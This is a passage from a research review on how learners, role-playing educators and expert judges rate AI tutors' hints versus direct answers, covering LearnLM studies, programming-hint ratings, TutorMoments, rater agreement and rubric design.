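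Judges' answers on learning goals may also partly repeat their verdict on the tutoring. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that when outside annotators rated transcripts of chatbots that make recommendations, their scores for many separate qualities reflected one overall impression. The setting is not education, but the tutoring judges had a similar task. In the LearnLM study, they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o on all five comparison points, which may reflect one general opinion of the tutor more than five separate judgments.

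For these reasons, the gap can't be attributed to position alone. The judges read the same conversations that the role-players had held, so a difference in conversations can't explain it. The LearnLM study also set the same recruitment standard for both pools, so a difference in expertise is unlikely.

### What an educator can't act out

These studies provide even less evidence about actual students. An educator with an advanced degree who plays a student stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 already knows the answer. This role-player can easily use a hint about the +5, while a real student may not know what to do with it. The role-player also can't learn the method from a full solution, because they already know it. When asked whether they achieved their learning goal, role-players have to guess what a student would have learned.

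The scenarios also partly determine what the student wants. The Python student is written to want a quick fix, and the *Hamlet* student is written to be bored and try to change the subject. An educator who likes a quick answer in these roles may only be playing the part well. If the scenarios had included more curious students, the same educators might have reported different preferences.

Some scripts also have role-players test the tutor. Under the Python plan, they should check whether the tutor helps them notice a mistake and then gives hints. A real student would seldom start a homework session with that aim. Transcript judges in the LearnLM study found that role-players had followed their personas in 93.4% of the conversations, but this doesn't measure how closely the scripts resemble real students.

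Many arena role-players evidently kept thinking as teachers. One complained that a tutor "Just gave away answers, didnt actually help me learn", and another noted that a lazier student would prefer the tutor that gave easy answers. Others stayed closer to the student's role. One praised GPT-4o for quickly giving a clear solution when the student was overwhelmed. The arena team says it used a separate pool of judges because playing a student well can conflict with evaluating the teaching. Role-play may therefore understate how much students like being given answers, because educators keep their professional standards, or overstate it, because they exaggerate a lazy student. The studies don't show which error is larger.

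The arena team argues that students answer a teacher's chain of questions partly because of the trust and respect between them, whereas learners tend to treat an AI system as a service. If so, someone who judges a transcript while imagining a classroom may overrate a tutor that keeps asking questions, because a student at home can leave the chat. An educator paid to finish at least ten turns is also unlikely to reveal this problem.

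### Google as developer and examiner

Google trained LearnLM, wrote the scenarios and rubric, and ran both evaluations. It had trained LearnLM to follow teaching instructions, and every scenario included them in a system instruction. This would tend to favour LearnLM, although schools and software companies had told Google they wanted this skill.

To limit bias, the team hid from participants which model they were using, randomised the order of the tutors, and gave both tutors in a pair the same instructions and materials. It also published the role-players' less favourable results. These steps do more to prevent bias in the comparison within each pair than in the choice of scenarios and questions.

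Google's public summaries leave out the less favourable results. In a blog post on the December 2024 report, Google says that pedagogy experts and "testers" preferred LearnLM to other models. If the testers are the role-players, they clearly preferred it only to GPT-4o. On its product page, Google says that educators preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro for its pedagogy and for helping with learning goals. It doesn't mention that, among educators playing students, the model tied with ChatGPT-4o on helping with learning goals.

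### Later tests of the gap

No independent team appears to have repeated either comparison. The closest is Google's own medical-education study, which it added to *LearnLM* in 2025. Eighteen medical students used 50 new scenarios to hold 290 conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach reviewed the transcripts. The students were real, but they too followed scripts, including one for acting passive, with suggested phrases such as "I don't know, what do you think?"

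The physicians preferred LearnLM on all five of their comparison points, including better tutoring (+6.1%) and likeness to a very good human tutor (+6.8%). The students leaned towards LearnLM on all four of theirs, but not decisively, although their largest average (+9.9%, for the more enjoyable tutor) was higher than both of those figures. The students' result probably looks less decisive partly because they rated each of the 145 pairs once, while the physicians typically rated each pair three times.

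Here too, the students and physicians answered different questions. According to *How Google’s AI can help transform health professions education* (Schaekermann and Jhun, 2025), the students judged overall experience, whether the tutor met their learning needs, enjoyment and ease of understanding, while the physicians judged the quality of the tutoring. Both groups leaned toward the same tutor, so the study gives little support to the idea that students prefer the tutor that teachers reject. The students' preference was clearest on enjoyment.

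*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM in UK classrooms with real students and supervising tutors, but it did not repeat the comparison between role-players and judges. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a language model to play students and choose between answers. This makes preferences easy to collect, but the paper warns that they can differ from those of real students, and that the style a student prefers may not be the best for learning.

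A study outside education suggests a way to separate the effect of taking part in a dialogue from the effect of the question asked. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated dialogues they had taken part in, and three outside annotators rated the same dialogues as if they had been the users. A tutoring study could likewise ask transcript judges to answer the role-players' question as if they were the student, before showing them any rubric. If the judges then tied Gemini with ChatGPT-4o, the wording or the rubric would be the likelier cause of the original gap between judges and role-players. If they still put Gemini first, the likelier cause would be taking part, including the wait for each reply.

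## How do actual learners rate hints and direct answers?

Few studies ask learners to compare a hint with a direct answer. In most studies, the tutor offers only hints, so learners can call a hint unhelpful but can't choose the solution instead. Still, the evidence suggests that many learners like hints, and that their complaints are often about a particular hint rather than hints in general.

### The same sessions, rated by learners and by educators

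Jurenka and colleagues (2024) compared Google's LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0 prompted to act as a tutor. After the 45-minute sessions, 33 learners rated Gemini 1.0 and 27 rated LearnLM-Tutor. Learners scored LearnLM-Tutor higher on most of the seven questions, but the only statistically significant difference was that LearnLM-Tutor's learners felt more confident that they could apply what they had learnt on their own.

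We can conclude little from the other six questions because the groups were small. With 33 and 27 people, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the team's correction for asking seven questions raises that minimum. The study could easily have missed a moderate preference for either tutor.

Educators then rated the tutors' replies in the same conversations. They rated LearnLM-Tutor significantly better at keeping the student actively participating, but lower, though not significantly, for speaking encouragingly. The team describes the educators' results as similar in pattern to the learners', which is evidence against a simple split between learners who want answers and teachers who want hints. However, the similarity is loose because the two groups answered different questions. LearnLM-Tutor's replies were also shorter,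 averaging 298 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 423, so both groups may have been favoring shorter replies.

One of the seven questions did ask how good the tutor was at not giving away answers. Its wording implies that withholding answers is good, so a high score shows that learners noticed the withholding but not that they wanted it. Comparing scores across versions of the tutor is more useful. Between the second and third versions, the learners' average on this question rose from 0.44 to 0.86, and the educators' score for teaching rose from 0.59 to 0.89, but the learners' overall rating of the tutor barely moved, from 0.81 to 0.83. Learners apparently noticed that the tutor was holding back more and liked the tutor about as much as before. This is only suggestive, because the versions differed in other ways too and the table of scores gives no group sizes.

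These learners also had little reason to hurry. They chose a video from a list, and Google's team paid them £15 an hour, plus a possible £5 bonus for finishing the session.

A separate test in the same report comes closer than *PATS* to comparing crowd workers with educators. Generalists asked both tutors to quiz them on a topic, and pedagogy experts then read the quizzes. The generalists preferred LearnLM-Tutor by 2.13 wins per loss, and the experts by 2.11. Unlike the generalists, the experts only read the quizzes and judged which was the better tutoring conversation, but neither difference seems to have mattered much. Quizzes involve fewer choices between a hint and a full solution than homework help does, so the two groups may not agree as closely on homework help.

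### Which hints learners found useful

Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, asked learners to rate individual hints. Their 41 participants were adults in the United States with an average age of 25, and 38 reported a university degree. Each answered 30 short factual science questions. Ten questions came without hints, ten with "static" hints that a language model had written in advance, and ten with "dynamic" hints that took the participant's wrong attempts into account. Participants could ask for up to four hints per question and rated each one after seeing the correct answer.

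Participants liked hints that connected the question to something they already knew. When the question asked for the most abundant metal in the earth's crust, one effective hint was to think of the metals in foil and cans. They disliked hints that added nothing to the question or gave the answer away. For example, when the question asked for the name of the energy needed to remove an electron from a gaseous atom, one hint was to think about removing an electron, and another was that the term involved "ionization".

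Hints also failed when participants didn't know the words in the question, or knew the concept but couldn't recall its name. The second problem comes partly from asking factual questions, because a student can't work out a forgotten name the way they can work out the next step in solving 3x + 5 = 20 from a good hint.

Some participants welcomed hints that helped them guess the answer without teaching them anything, such as the answer's first letter, while others found them misleading. Across all 1,149 hints, learners tended to be more satisfied when a hint taught them something new (a correlation of 0.50) and, to a lesser extent, when it gave the answer away (0.22). The analysis left out five people who had asked for fewer than five hints, and they may have been among those who least wanted hints.

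Participants showed no clear preference between static and dynamic hints. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly, 20 of the 41 participants found static hints more helpful for answering, and 23 thought dynamic hints did more for their understanding. Participants answered about 7.6 of ten questions correctly with static hints and 7.9 with dynamic ones, compared with 6.4 without hints. Jangra and Muresan conclude from the written comments that static hints gave richer context while dynamic ones led more directly to the answer. The 23 participants who favored dynamic hints for understanding are only weak evidence against this, because 23 is close to half of 41.

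Dynamic hints were most useful after a mistake. When a participant had just given a wrong answer, a dynamic hint led directly to a correct answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for a static hint. Participants who hadn't tried an answer were less satisfied with dynamic hints than with static ones, probably because the system had no attempt to adapt to.

### The same programming hints, rated by students and experts

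These participants had volunteered for a quiz, whereas *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from students doing graded coursework in an online master's programme. GPT-4 wrote hints of a sentence or two for students whose Python code was not working, with instructions not to reveal the answer or any code. Of the 74 students on the course, 34 asked for hints, and they rated 139 hints as helpful or unhelpful.

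Two experts with long experience teaching Python then rated the same hints together. They called a hint high-quality only if it was correct, informative, easy to understand and not so detailed that it left the student nothing to work out.

| | Experts: high quality | Experts: low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Student: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Student: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

Students and experts agreed on 91 hints (65.5%), but the kappa is only about 0.26 because both groups approved of most hints. Experts approved 76% of the hints, while students approved 57%.

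Phung and colleagues looked into why students found 37 hints unhelpful when experts had rated them highly. In ten cases, the student seemed to want more detailed help. In another 16, the hint itself missed something. Eight of these did not address what the student was worried about, and four added nothing to an earlier hint. The other four either dealt with a small bug when the student's whole approach was wrong, or failed to acknowledge that the student was on the right track. The team could not identify a reason for the remaining 11 hints.

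One student wanted to know how to combine spreadsheets when one file had only a single sheet. The hint was a question about whether the file path was correct. It met the experts' criteria for a good hint but didn't address what the student was asking. A better hint could have satisfied both the experts and the student without giving away any code.

So a desire for more help explains at least 10 of the 37 mismatches, and at most 21 if it also caused every unexplained one. The study may still understate how much students wanted solutions. Students never saw a solution to compare with the hint, and those who wanted finished code may have been among the 40 who never asked for a hint.

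The opposite mismatch was rarer. Most of the 11 hints that students found helpful but experts rated low were partly wrong, and the students may have fixed their code using the correct parts. This supports the worry that learners miss errors, although a partly wrong hint can still help someone who is stuck.

Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, made a similar comparison using English essays. Nearly 2,000 university students could click "like" or "dislike" on AI comments about their grammar, and four experienced teachers rated a sample of the same comments on a five-point scale. The teachers' ratings averaged 4.12 for comments students had liked and 3.83 for those they had disliked. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the paper concludes that teachers and students judge fundamentally different things.

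That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Students rated only about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of those ratings were likes, so there were very few dislikes to analyse. The small difference was in the direction one would expect if the groups partly agreed. The study also can't show whether students prefer hints, because nearly all the comments stated the correction outright.

### What students do when the tutor holds back

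A student who dislikes a hint can ask for the answer instead of rating it. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, studied this behaviour in nine collections of tutoring chats. Four are benchmarks built to represent good tutoring, and five come from chatbots that real students used. The paper reports 9,490 chats in total, but its counts of scored chats add up to 9,098.

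The team used GPT-5-mini to score both sides of each conversation. The first score, from 1 to 5, measures scaffolding, which means guiding the student with questions and small hints without revealing the answer. The second measures uptake and ranges from -1, when the student ignores the tutor's guidance and sets the direction, to +1, when the student follows the guidance. On a sample of chats that humans had labelled for scaffolding, the model distinguished good scaffolding from poor with 93.8% accuracy. The uptake scores are less certain, since two human raters agreed with 78.9% of them on average.

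| Chats with real students | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Student uptake (-1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors, school maths | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| Scaffolding chatbot, Khan Academy maths | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Scaffolding chatbot, English writing | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| Scaffolding chatbot, university science and engineering | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary chatbot, coding coursework | 1.67 | -0.02 |
| Ordinary chatbot, university maths | 1.41 | -0.07 |

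Students followed the writing and engineering chatbots much less than pupils followed human tutors. The Khan Academy chats look better partly because the collection was filtered to show effective use. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students can ignore a chatbot with few social consequences, since it can't think them rude or slow. The Google arena team made a similar point about the trust between students and teachers. But the human tutors also opened the conversation and set the task, while students brought their own questions to the chatbots, and this difference alone could explain much of the gap.

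In the chatbots designed to scaffold, more scaffolding went with slightly more uptake (a correlation of 0.35 across the three collections), whereas we would expect less uptake if hints drove students away. Scaffolding could increase uptake, or uptake could lead the tutor to keep scaffolding. In one engineering chat, the tutor kept guiding until the student demanded the answer, then gave it. A chat like this scores low on both measures because the student's refusal ended the scaffolding.

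Low uptake isn't necessarily a bad rating either, because a student who ignores the tutor's question to ask a better one also scores low. The measure shows that students often take charge of the conversation, but not that they would have preferred a worked solution.

Students' comments in smaller studies suggest that whether they prefer hints or direct answers depends on how stuck they are. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) quotes a student whose group was "very lost" and asked the tutor to walk them through the task, but "all [it] did was ask us questions." In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a four-week design study of a programming tutor for school pupils, learners asked for several attempts and small hints before a full answer, and one liked being offered the choice between a hint and working alone. University students in *Design and Deployment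 of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) rated their hint-giving tutor well, but some struggled to turn its hints into a working program.

Surveys disagree on whether students prefer hints or direct help. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, 65.6% of students said they wanted hints when stuck. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 educators and 90 students. Educators generally favoured indirect help, while students leaned towards direct help. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the first survey offered "the correct answer", which sounds like cheating, while the second asked about direct help with code, which sounds like getting unstuck. Neither survey showed students actual replies, so both are weaker evidence than the evidence from the programming hints.

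### Whose preference should count?

The argument for asking learners to rate replies is that they know things a transcript doesn't show. Neagu and colleagues note that the same guiding question can help a student who is working through a difficulty and frustrate one who has been stuck for hours. An educator reading the chat sees the same words in both cases. Coyne and colleagues argue that expert ratings alone can miss whether feedback is usable. Learners can also recognise good feedback. In *Feedback That Clicks* (2025), physics students ranked three pieces of AI feedback, and most gave first place to the version whose prompt included principles of effective feedback, ahead of the one from their own prompt.

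The argument for relying on educators' ratings is that students can feel helped without learning. Jurenka and colleagues doubt that learners can always judge teaching, and warn that ready answers can give students an illusion of mastery. Someone who has just read the worked solution to 3x + 5 = 20 may feel that they understand it until they try to solve 4x + 7 = 31. Some educators also doubt students' aims. One in the STEM study said students often just want the right answer so they can "check the box and move on."

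Jangra and Muresan found almost no correlation (0.06) between the type of hint participants considered more helpful for answering and the type they had scored better with. This offers little support for the educators, because each participant answered only ten questions with each type, so the difference in their scores was largely luck. Even learners who judged the hints perfectly would have shown a weak correlation.

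Educators also make mistakes. After a study of programming hints, Phung's group let students ask a human instructor for feedback when the AI's help fell short. According to a summary in *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026), the instructors' feedback was incorrect or insufficient about half the time. The cases were probably harder than usual, and writing feedback is a different task from rating it, but the result is a reason not to assume an educator's judgment is correct.

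Changing a tutor to suit one group can also lower its ratings from the other. Google's team made LearnLM-Tutor ask fewer questions because earlier versions had frustrated users. Educators rated the new version better on not asking too many questions but worse on not giving away answers too quickly.

The programming hints suggest the two sides conflict less often than the argument implies. In the 16 cases where the hint missed something, the student knew what was wrong, and an expert looking for the same fault would probably have agreed. When Phung and colleagues tested this by adding criteria such as whether the hint addressed the student's main concern, the experts rated all 16 hints as low-quality. Learners' ratings should carry a lot of weight in such cases, because the complaint is about a fact the learner is well placed to know.

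The ten cases where the student wanted more detail differ from the others because better information about the student wouldn't settle them. Phung and colleagues left these aside. In a course, the teacher sets the goal and has good reason to insist on a hint, while an adult fixing a spreadsheet for work may reasonably want the answer. Developers can't tell from a thumbs-down alone whether the student wanted more detail or a more relevant hint. If they train on these ratings without finding out, the tutor may learn to give more answers even when the student only wanted a more relevant hint.

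## Do educators agree with one another, and do they always prefer the hint?

Experienced teachers often judge the same reply differently, so developers who decide to follow educators' ratings still have to choose which educators to follow. Educators also don't always prefer hints. Depending on the student, they may want the tutor to give less help than a hint, or to stop asking questions and explain.

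### How closely educators agree

Jurenka and colleagues report overall alphas of 0.359 for LearnLM-Tutor and 0.325 for Gemini 1.0, but agreement varied widely across the nine qualities these figures combine. For LearnLM-Tutor's replies, raters agreed fairly well on whether the tutor kept the student participating (0.663) and explained concepts clearly (0.657). They agreed much less on whether it guided the student to an answer with appropriate steps (0.319), the quality closest to the choice between a hint and a solution. Agreement on whether the tutor identified the student's goal or prior knowledge was barely above chance (0.031).

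The team reported the majority verdict for each reply that had at least three ratings. How much a majority vote helps depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose that every reply has a correct verdict, that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that each rater independently gives the correct verdict with probability p. Then

alpha = (2p − 1)²

An alpha of 0.359 would mean that each rater is right about 80% of the time, and a majority of three such raters would be right about 90% of the time.

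| Quality rated (LearnLM-Tutor) | Alpha | One rater correct | Majority of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the student participating | 0.663 | 91% | 98% |
| Explains concepts | 0.657 | 91% | 97% |
| All nine qualities | 0.359 | 80% | 90% |
| Guides the student to an answer | 0.319 | 78% | 88% |
| Identifies the student's goal | 0.031 | 59% | 63% |

On these assumptions, majority votes are accurate enough to compare two tutors on guiding the student, but not on identifying the student's goal. The last row may be too pessimistic, because alpha can fall close to zero when nearly all ratings are the same and the few exceptions are scattered.

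Majority voting helps less when raters disagree because they have different standards. Suppose 70% of educators would give the hint to the student who answered x = 25/3, and 30% would give the solution. A panel of three will then choose the hint 78% of the time and the solution 22%, even though nobody has made a mistake. A larger panel will choose the hint more often, but only because educators who prefer the solution are less likely to form a majority.

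The low alpha for guiding could reflect disagreement among educators about whether the student needed guidance or about whether the tutor gave it, and a single alpha can't separate the two.

A newer dataset records more directly what teachers thought the student needed. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, August 2026) introduced TutorMoments, a test built from transcripts of online maths tutoring for American children in grades 2 to 7. Twenty-seven people with more than three years of maths teaching experience looked for moments when the tutor made, or should have made, one of two moves. The first was scaffolding, which here means making the problem more accessible. The second was pushing for rigor, which means asking for harder thinking, for example by having the student explain a correct answer.

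One teacher picked each moment, and several others independently described what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked. A language model then turned these descriptions into labels. When more than one teacher commented on whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigor.

These percentages are not corrected for chance. Of the moments that ended up with a label, about three-quarters called for scaffolding. Two teachers who labelled moments at random in that proportion would agree 61% of the time, and three would all agree 42% of the time. The teachers' agreement was therefore modest if most moments had two comments, and better if most had three or more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement arose because teachers were thinking of different points in the exchange.

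Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) settled disagreements by majority vote, so if two teachers call for rigor and one for scaffolding, the correct answer becomes rigor. The team left out moments on which the experienced teachers were evenly split, which reduced the set from 1,536 to 998. A tutor that does well on the remaining moments may still make choices that many teachers would reject.

Disagreement is also common among university teachers who use the same textbook. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had 16 American professors of contract law choose between unlabelled answers to students' questions. Some answers came from colleagues and others from two Google AI products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. When two professors compared the same Gemini answer with the same colleague's answer, they agreed about 77% of the time on questions of policy,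 68% on particular cases or statutes, 65% on legal doctrine and 65% on hypothetical cases.

Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard. But part of the agreement comes from a general preference for Gemini's answers, which the professors chose over their colleagues' 76% of the time. Two professors who each chose Gemini at random at that rate would agree 63% of the time. The professors agreed well above that rate on policy questions (77%), but barely above it on doctrine and hypothetical cases (65%). They may share a standard that favours Gemini overall, but on doctrine and hypotheticals they agreed little about when a colleague's answer was better.

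### When a hint is too much help

TutorMoments counts hints and leading questions as scaffolding, along with worked examples and supplied answers, so teachers could criticise a hint for doing too much of the student's work. Teachers can't make this criticism when they only choose between a hint and a solution, and tests that always penalise revealing the answer don't allow for it either.

Zhang and colleagues use "over-scaffolding" for help that makes a task easier than the situation requires. The teachers' examples included giving away key steps, explaining too much, interrupting a student's productive struggle, and helping before the student had shown what they could do. In one case, a student starting a new problem said they didn't need help, but the tutor led them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher objected that this kept the student from trying alone and the tutor from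 seeing what the student understood.

To test AI tutors, the team stopped each transcript at the chosen moment and had a language model take over as the tutor for three messages, while another model played the student. They used 520 moments, half suited to scaffolding and half to rigor. A tutor succeeded if it made the right kind of move without over-scaffolding. Each model got either a plain prompt telling it to use what it knew about great tutoring or a fuller one explaining when to scaffold and when to push for rigor. The team tested seven models, and the table shows three of them.

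| Tutor | Right move, scaffolding moments | Right move, rigor moments | Avoided over-scaffolding, all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45.8% | 18.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT 5.5, plain prompt | 26.9% | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT 5.5, fuller prompt | 77.3% | 53.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 72.7% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fuller prompt | 89.6% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 61.5% | 20.8% | 46.2% |
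| Claude Opus 4.8, fuller prompt | 85.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |

With the plain prompt, each of the seven models made the right move in at most 22.3% of the rigor moments. All of them improved with the fuller prompt, so the low scores partly reflect default behaviour rather than ability. But the fuller prompt also described the behaviour that the test rewards, so the higher scores partly measure how well the models follow instructions.

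The human scores are a poor measure of how well people tutor. The team asked teachers to flag ineffective tutoring, so the test focuses on moments these tutors handled badly. The tutors were also trained volunteers or college students on work-study programmes, and they did not have the fuller prompt. Ai2, the research institute that released the test, says the scores do not show that AI tutors outperform human teachers.

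The scores for rigor are also less reliable than those for scaffolding. In a check against teachers' descriptions of human tutoring, Claude Opus 4.8, which did the scoring, found only 55% of the pushes for rigor that the teachers had noted, compared with 90% of the scaffolding. So the models may have pushed for rigor more often than the table shows. This would not change the main result for the plain prompt, since even twice GPT 5.5's score would be under 10%.

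A high score also doesn't show that a tutor adapts to the student. The test doesn't penalise a tutor for pushing for rigor at a scaffolding moment if it also scaffolds, so a tutor can do well by asking for explanations everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8's rigor score quadrupled with the fuller prompt, but the difference between its moves at rigor moments and at scaffolding moments barely changed. With that prompt, most of the models asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors.

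### When the tutor should stop asking

Teachers in a UK classroom trial often removed this kind of request from an AI tutor's messages. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a joint study by Google and the maths platform Eedi, 17 qualified teachers supervised LearnLM as it tutored students aged 13 to 15. A session began when a student got a multiple-choice question wrong. LearnLM's system instruction was to ask Socratic questions (questions that lead students to find their own mistakes) and not to give the answer. A teacher then approved, edited or replaced each message it drafted, and was supposed to revise the draft until they would be happy to send it themselves.

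The tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without changes. Including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji, raises the figure to 76.4%. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words. The team found five factual errors and no harmful content in the drafts, so the tutors seldom had to correct the AI's mistakes.

The most common reason for an edit was the pace of the conversation (44.3% of edits), followed by clarity (33.6%) and tone (19.5%). Edits for pace typically let a student move on after finding the right answer. In one example, the student had chosen correctly and LearnLM asked them to explain why in their own words. The tutor kept LearnLM's praise but replaced the question with an explanation that, after subtracting 3, the whole expression p − 3 has to be multiplied by 4.

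All five tutors the team interviewed raised this problem. One described LearnLM probing a correct answer further while the student was thinking, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another said students often became frustrated and lost interest in the question, so she overrode the draft. Learners in other studies also complained about tutors that kept asking questions.

Tutors could make a question clearer without giving away more of the answer. LearnLM generated a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and a tutor replaced it with one about how many students were in the class. Both versions leave the answer to the student, but the second is easier to understand. Similarly, students who complained in Phung and colleagues' study of programming hints often wanted a more relevant hint, not necessarily the solution.

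The approval rate probably overstates how much the tutors liked LearnLM's questions. Approving a draft takes less effort than rewriting it, and tutors sometimes helped several students at once. They also never saw a draft that gave the solution beside the hint, so we don't know how often they would have preferred the hint. The edits are stronger evidence because making them took extra work. If the 44.3% figure is right, tutors changed the pace in about 11% of all drafts.

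Supervising LearnLM may also have changed what the tutors considered good teaching. Three of the five said they had learned from its drafts. One said she used to focus on identifying the student's misconception herself, but now asked more questions about what had led the student to an answer. Educators who rate an AI tutor for weeks may therefore come to prefer its style, which would raise its ratings even if the AI hadn't changed.

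The trial can't show whether tutors were right to step in, because no group received LearnLM's drafts unedited. Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after supervised sessions and 60.7% after sessions with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain. A reader who commented on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objected that students in the supervised sessions had in effect had two tutors.

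Google had run into the same problem earlier with LearnLM-Tutor. When the team made the tutor ask fewer questions, educators rated it significantly higher on not asking too many questions but lower on not giving away answers too quickly. Jurenka and colleagues describe these two items as naturally opposed.

The educators' scores show that they noticed the change, but not which fault they considered worse. The rating form listed both as faults, and the team made the change because of feedback about users' frustration. The tutors' edits in the UK trial are better evidence that educators themselves object to withholding, because they were revising messages for real students, not filling in a form that listed it as a fault.

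The two items also conflict less than the LearnLM-Tutor results suggest. A tutor that generally asks fewer questions will tend to do better on one and worse on the other, but a tutor that hints when the student can use a hint and explains when they can't could do well on both. In TutorMoments, the fuller prompt raised every model's score at both scaffolding and rigor moments, so improving at one doesn't always mean getting worse at the other.

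Still, the teachers in TutorMoments often wanted a student with a correct answer to explain it, while the tutors in the UK trial often let that student move on. The teachers were reading transcripts of sessions that lasted nearly an hour, whereas the tutors were talking to students who had been interrupted in the middle of a quiz. A teacher reading a transcript can value a demand for an explanation without having to keep a teenager's attention. The students' ages and the aims of the sessions also differed, so we can't attribute the contrast only to whether the educators were reading or tutoring.

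### When the student asks for an explanation

The law professors judged a different kind of tutoring. The students' questions were typical of office hours, such as "What is the difference between restitution, reliance and expectation damages?", with no mistake to correct or conversation to continue. Professors chose which of two short answers they would rather give the student, considering clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. They made 2,918 choices, with no option to call a tie, and chose the AI's answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time.

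Salinas and colleagues then tested which features of the text predicted the choice. Their model resembles the Bradley-Terry formula but predicts the winner from differences in seven measured features. Three of the seven were statistically significant predictors.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | +0.634 | 65% |
| Pedagogical support | −0.371 | 41% |
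| Ease of reading | −0.262 | 43% |

The last column applies to two answers that differ in only one feature and would otherwise each win half the time. "Pedagogical support" combines how often an answer used question marks and scaffolding. Professors tended to choose longer answers that were harder to read and had fewer questions and less scaffolding. References to legal sources, nuanced reasoning, a confident tone and clear structure made no significant difference.

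These results don't show that professors dislike being asked to teach with questions. The pedagogical support score comes from surface features of the text, so it can't distinguish a rhetorical question from one that makes the student think. Both AI products had also been told to answer briefly and directly, which would discourage hints. If the professors preferred the AI's answers for their content, any feature more common in those answers could appear to help. Salinas and colleagues warn against treating the coefficients as causal effects. They also found that the AI's answers won more often than the seven features predicted.

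Still, the results make sense for this kind of question. A student who asks what a legal term means can't work out its definition from a hint, and a question in return may only delay the explanation. But a student who knows the rules could try to apply them to a hypothetical case. In one of the study's cases, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then shouts that the offer is withdrawn when the swimmers are halfway. A professor could reasonably ask the student when such an offer becomes binding. The analysis pools all types of question, so it can't show whether professors were more willing to choose answers that asked the student a question for hypothetical cases.

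### Effort, repeated failure and the type of question

Educators' choices seem to depend on what the student has already done. Teachers in TutorMoments wanted to scaffold when a student had a misconception or was struggling with a problem. They wanted to push for rigor when the student had been answering correctly or had just received help with a similar problem. These reasons favour the question about the +5 for the student who answered x = 25/3. If that student had already solved three such equations, the question might be too much help, and a teacher might prefer to ask the student to check the answer unaided.

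The evidence on effort is weaker than the evidence on success. Teachers objected to help that came before students had shown what they could do, which implies that a student should normally try first. But a student who writes little may be lazy, lost or shy, and a teacher reading a transcript often has to guess which, even though each calls for a different reply. In one TutorMoments session, a teacher couldn't tell whether the student had ignored the tutor's questions or answered by nodding.

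Repeated failure probably makes educators more willing to explain, but none of these studies measures how much. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators, who were computer scientists and language specialists rather than teachers, stated this rule most clearly. LearnLM-Tutor's rating form includes an item on getting a stuck student moving again, but a tutor could satisfy it with either a better hint or a solution. The UK tutors stepped in when students became frustrated, but when they edited replies for pace, the student typically already had the right answer. These studies therefore provide better evidence that educators stop asking questions after a student succeeds than that they give the solution after several failures.

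The type of question may matter as much as the student's progress. A student who asks how to solve 3x + 5 = 20 can use a hint to work out the rest. If they ask what "both sides" of an equation means, an educator would probably just explain it, judging by the law professors' choices. Comparing maths tutors with law professors is indirect, since the subjects, the students' ages and the instructions all differ.

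A better test would show the same educators the same hint and solution after different versions of the conversation. The student might have just made their first mistake, made the same mistake three times, not attempted the problem, or asked what a term means. Any change in an educator's choices between versions would then come from the situation, and any disagreement between educators about the same version would reflect a real difference in how they want to teach.

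## Does a written rubric change what raters reward?

The educators in those studies wanted a hint, an explanation or a harder question depending on the student's situation. A pedagogical rubric is an attempt to write down such judgments before anyone rates. It lists the qualities that count, describes what makes a reply good on each, and sometimes weights some qualities more heavily than others. Any of these choices can lead raters to favour a hint or a solution.

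The scores below are invented for illustration. They are for the two replies to the student who answered x = 25/3, first under a general rubric and then under a pedagogical one. Each item is worth 0 to 2 points.

| Item | Full working | Question about the +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Complete | 2 | 0 |
| Clear | 2 | 2 |
| **General rubric, total** | **6** | **4** |
| Shows where the student went wrong | 1 | 2 |
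| Leaves the work to the student | 0 | 2 |
| Gives the student something to do next | 0 | 2 |
| **Pedagogical rubric, total** | **1** | **6** |

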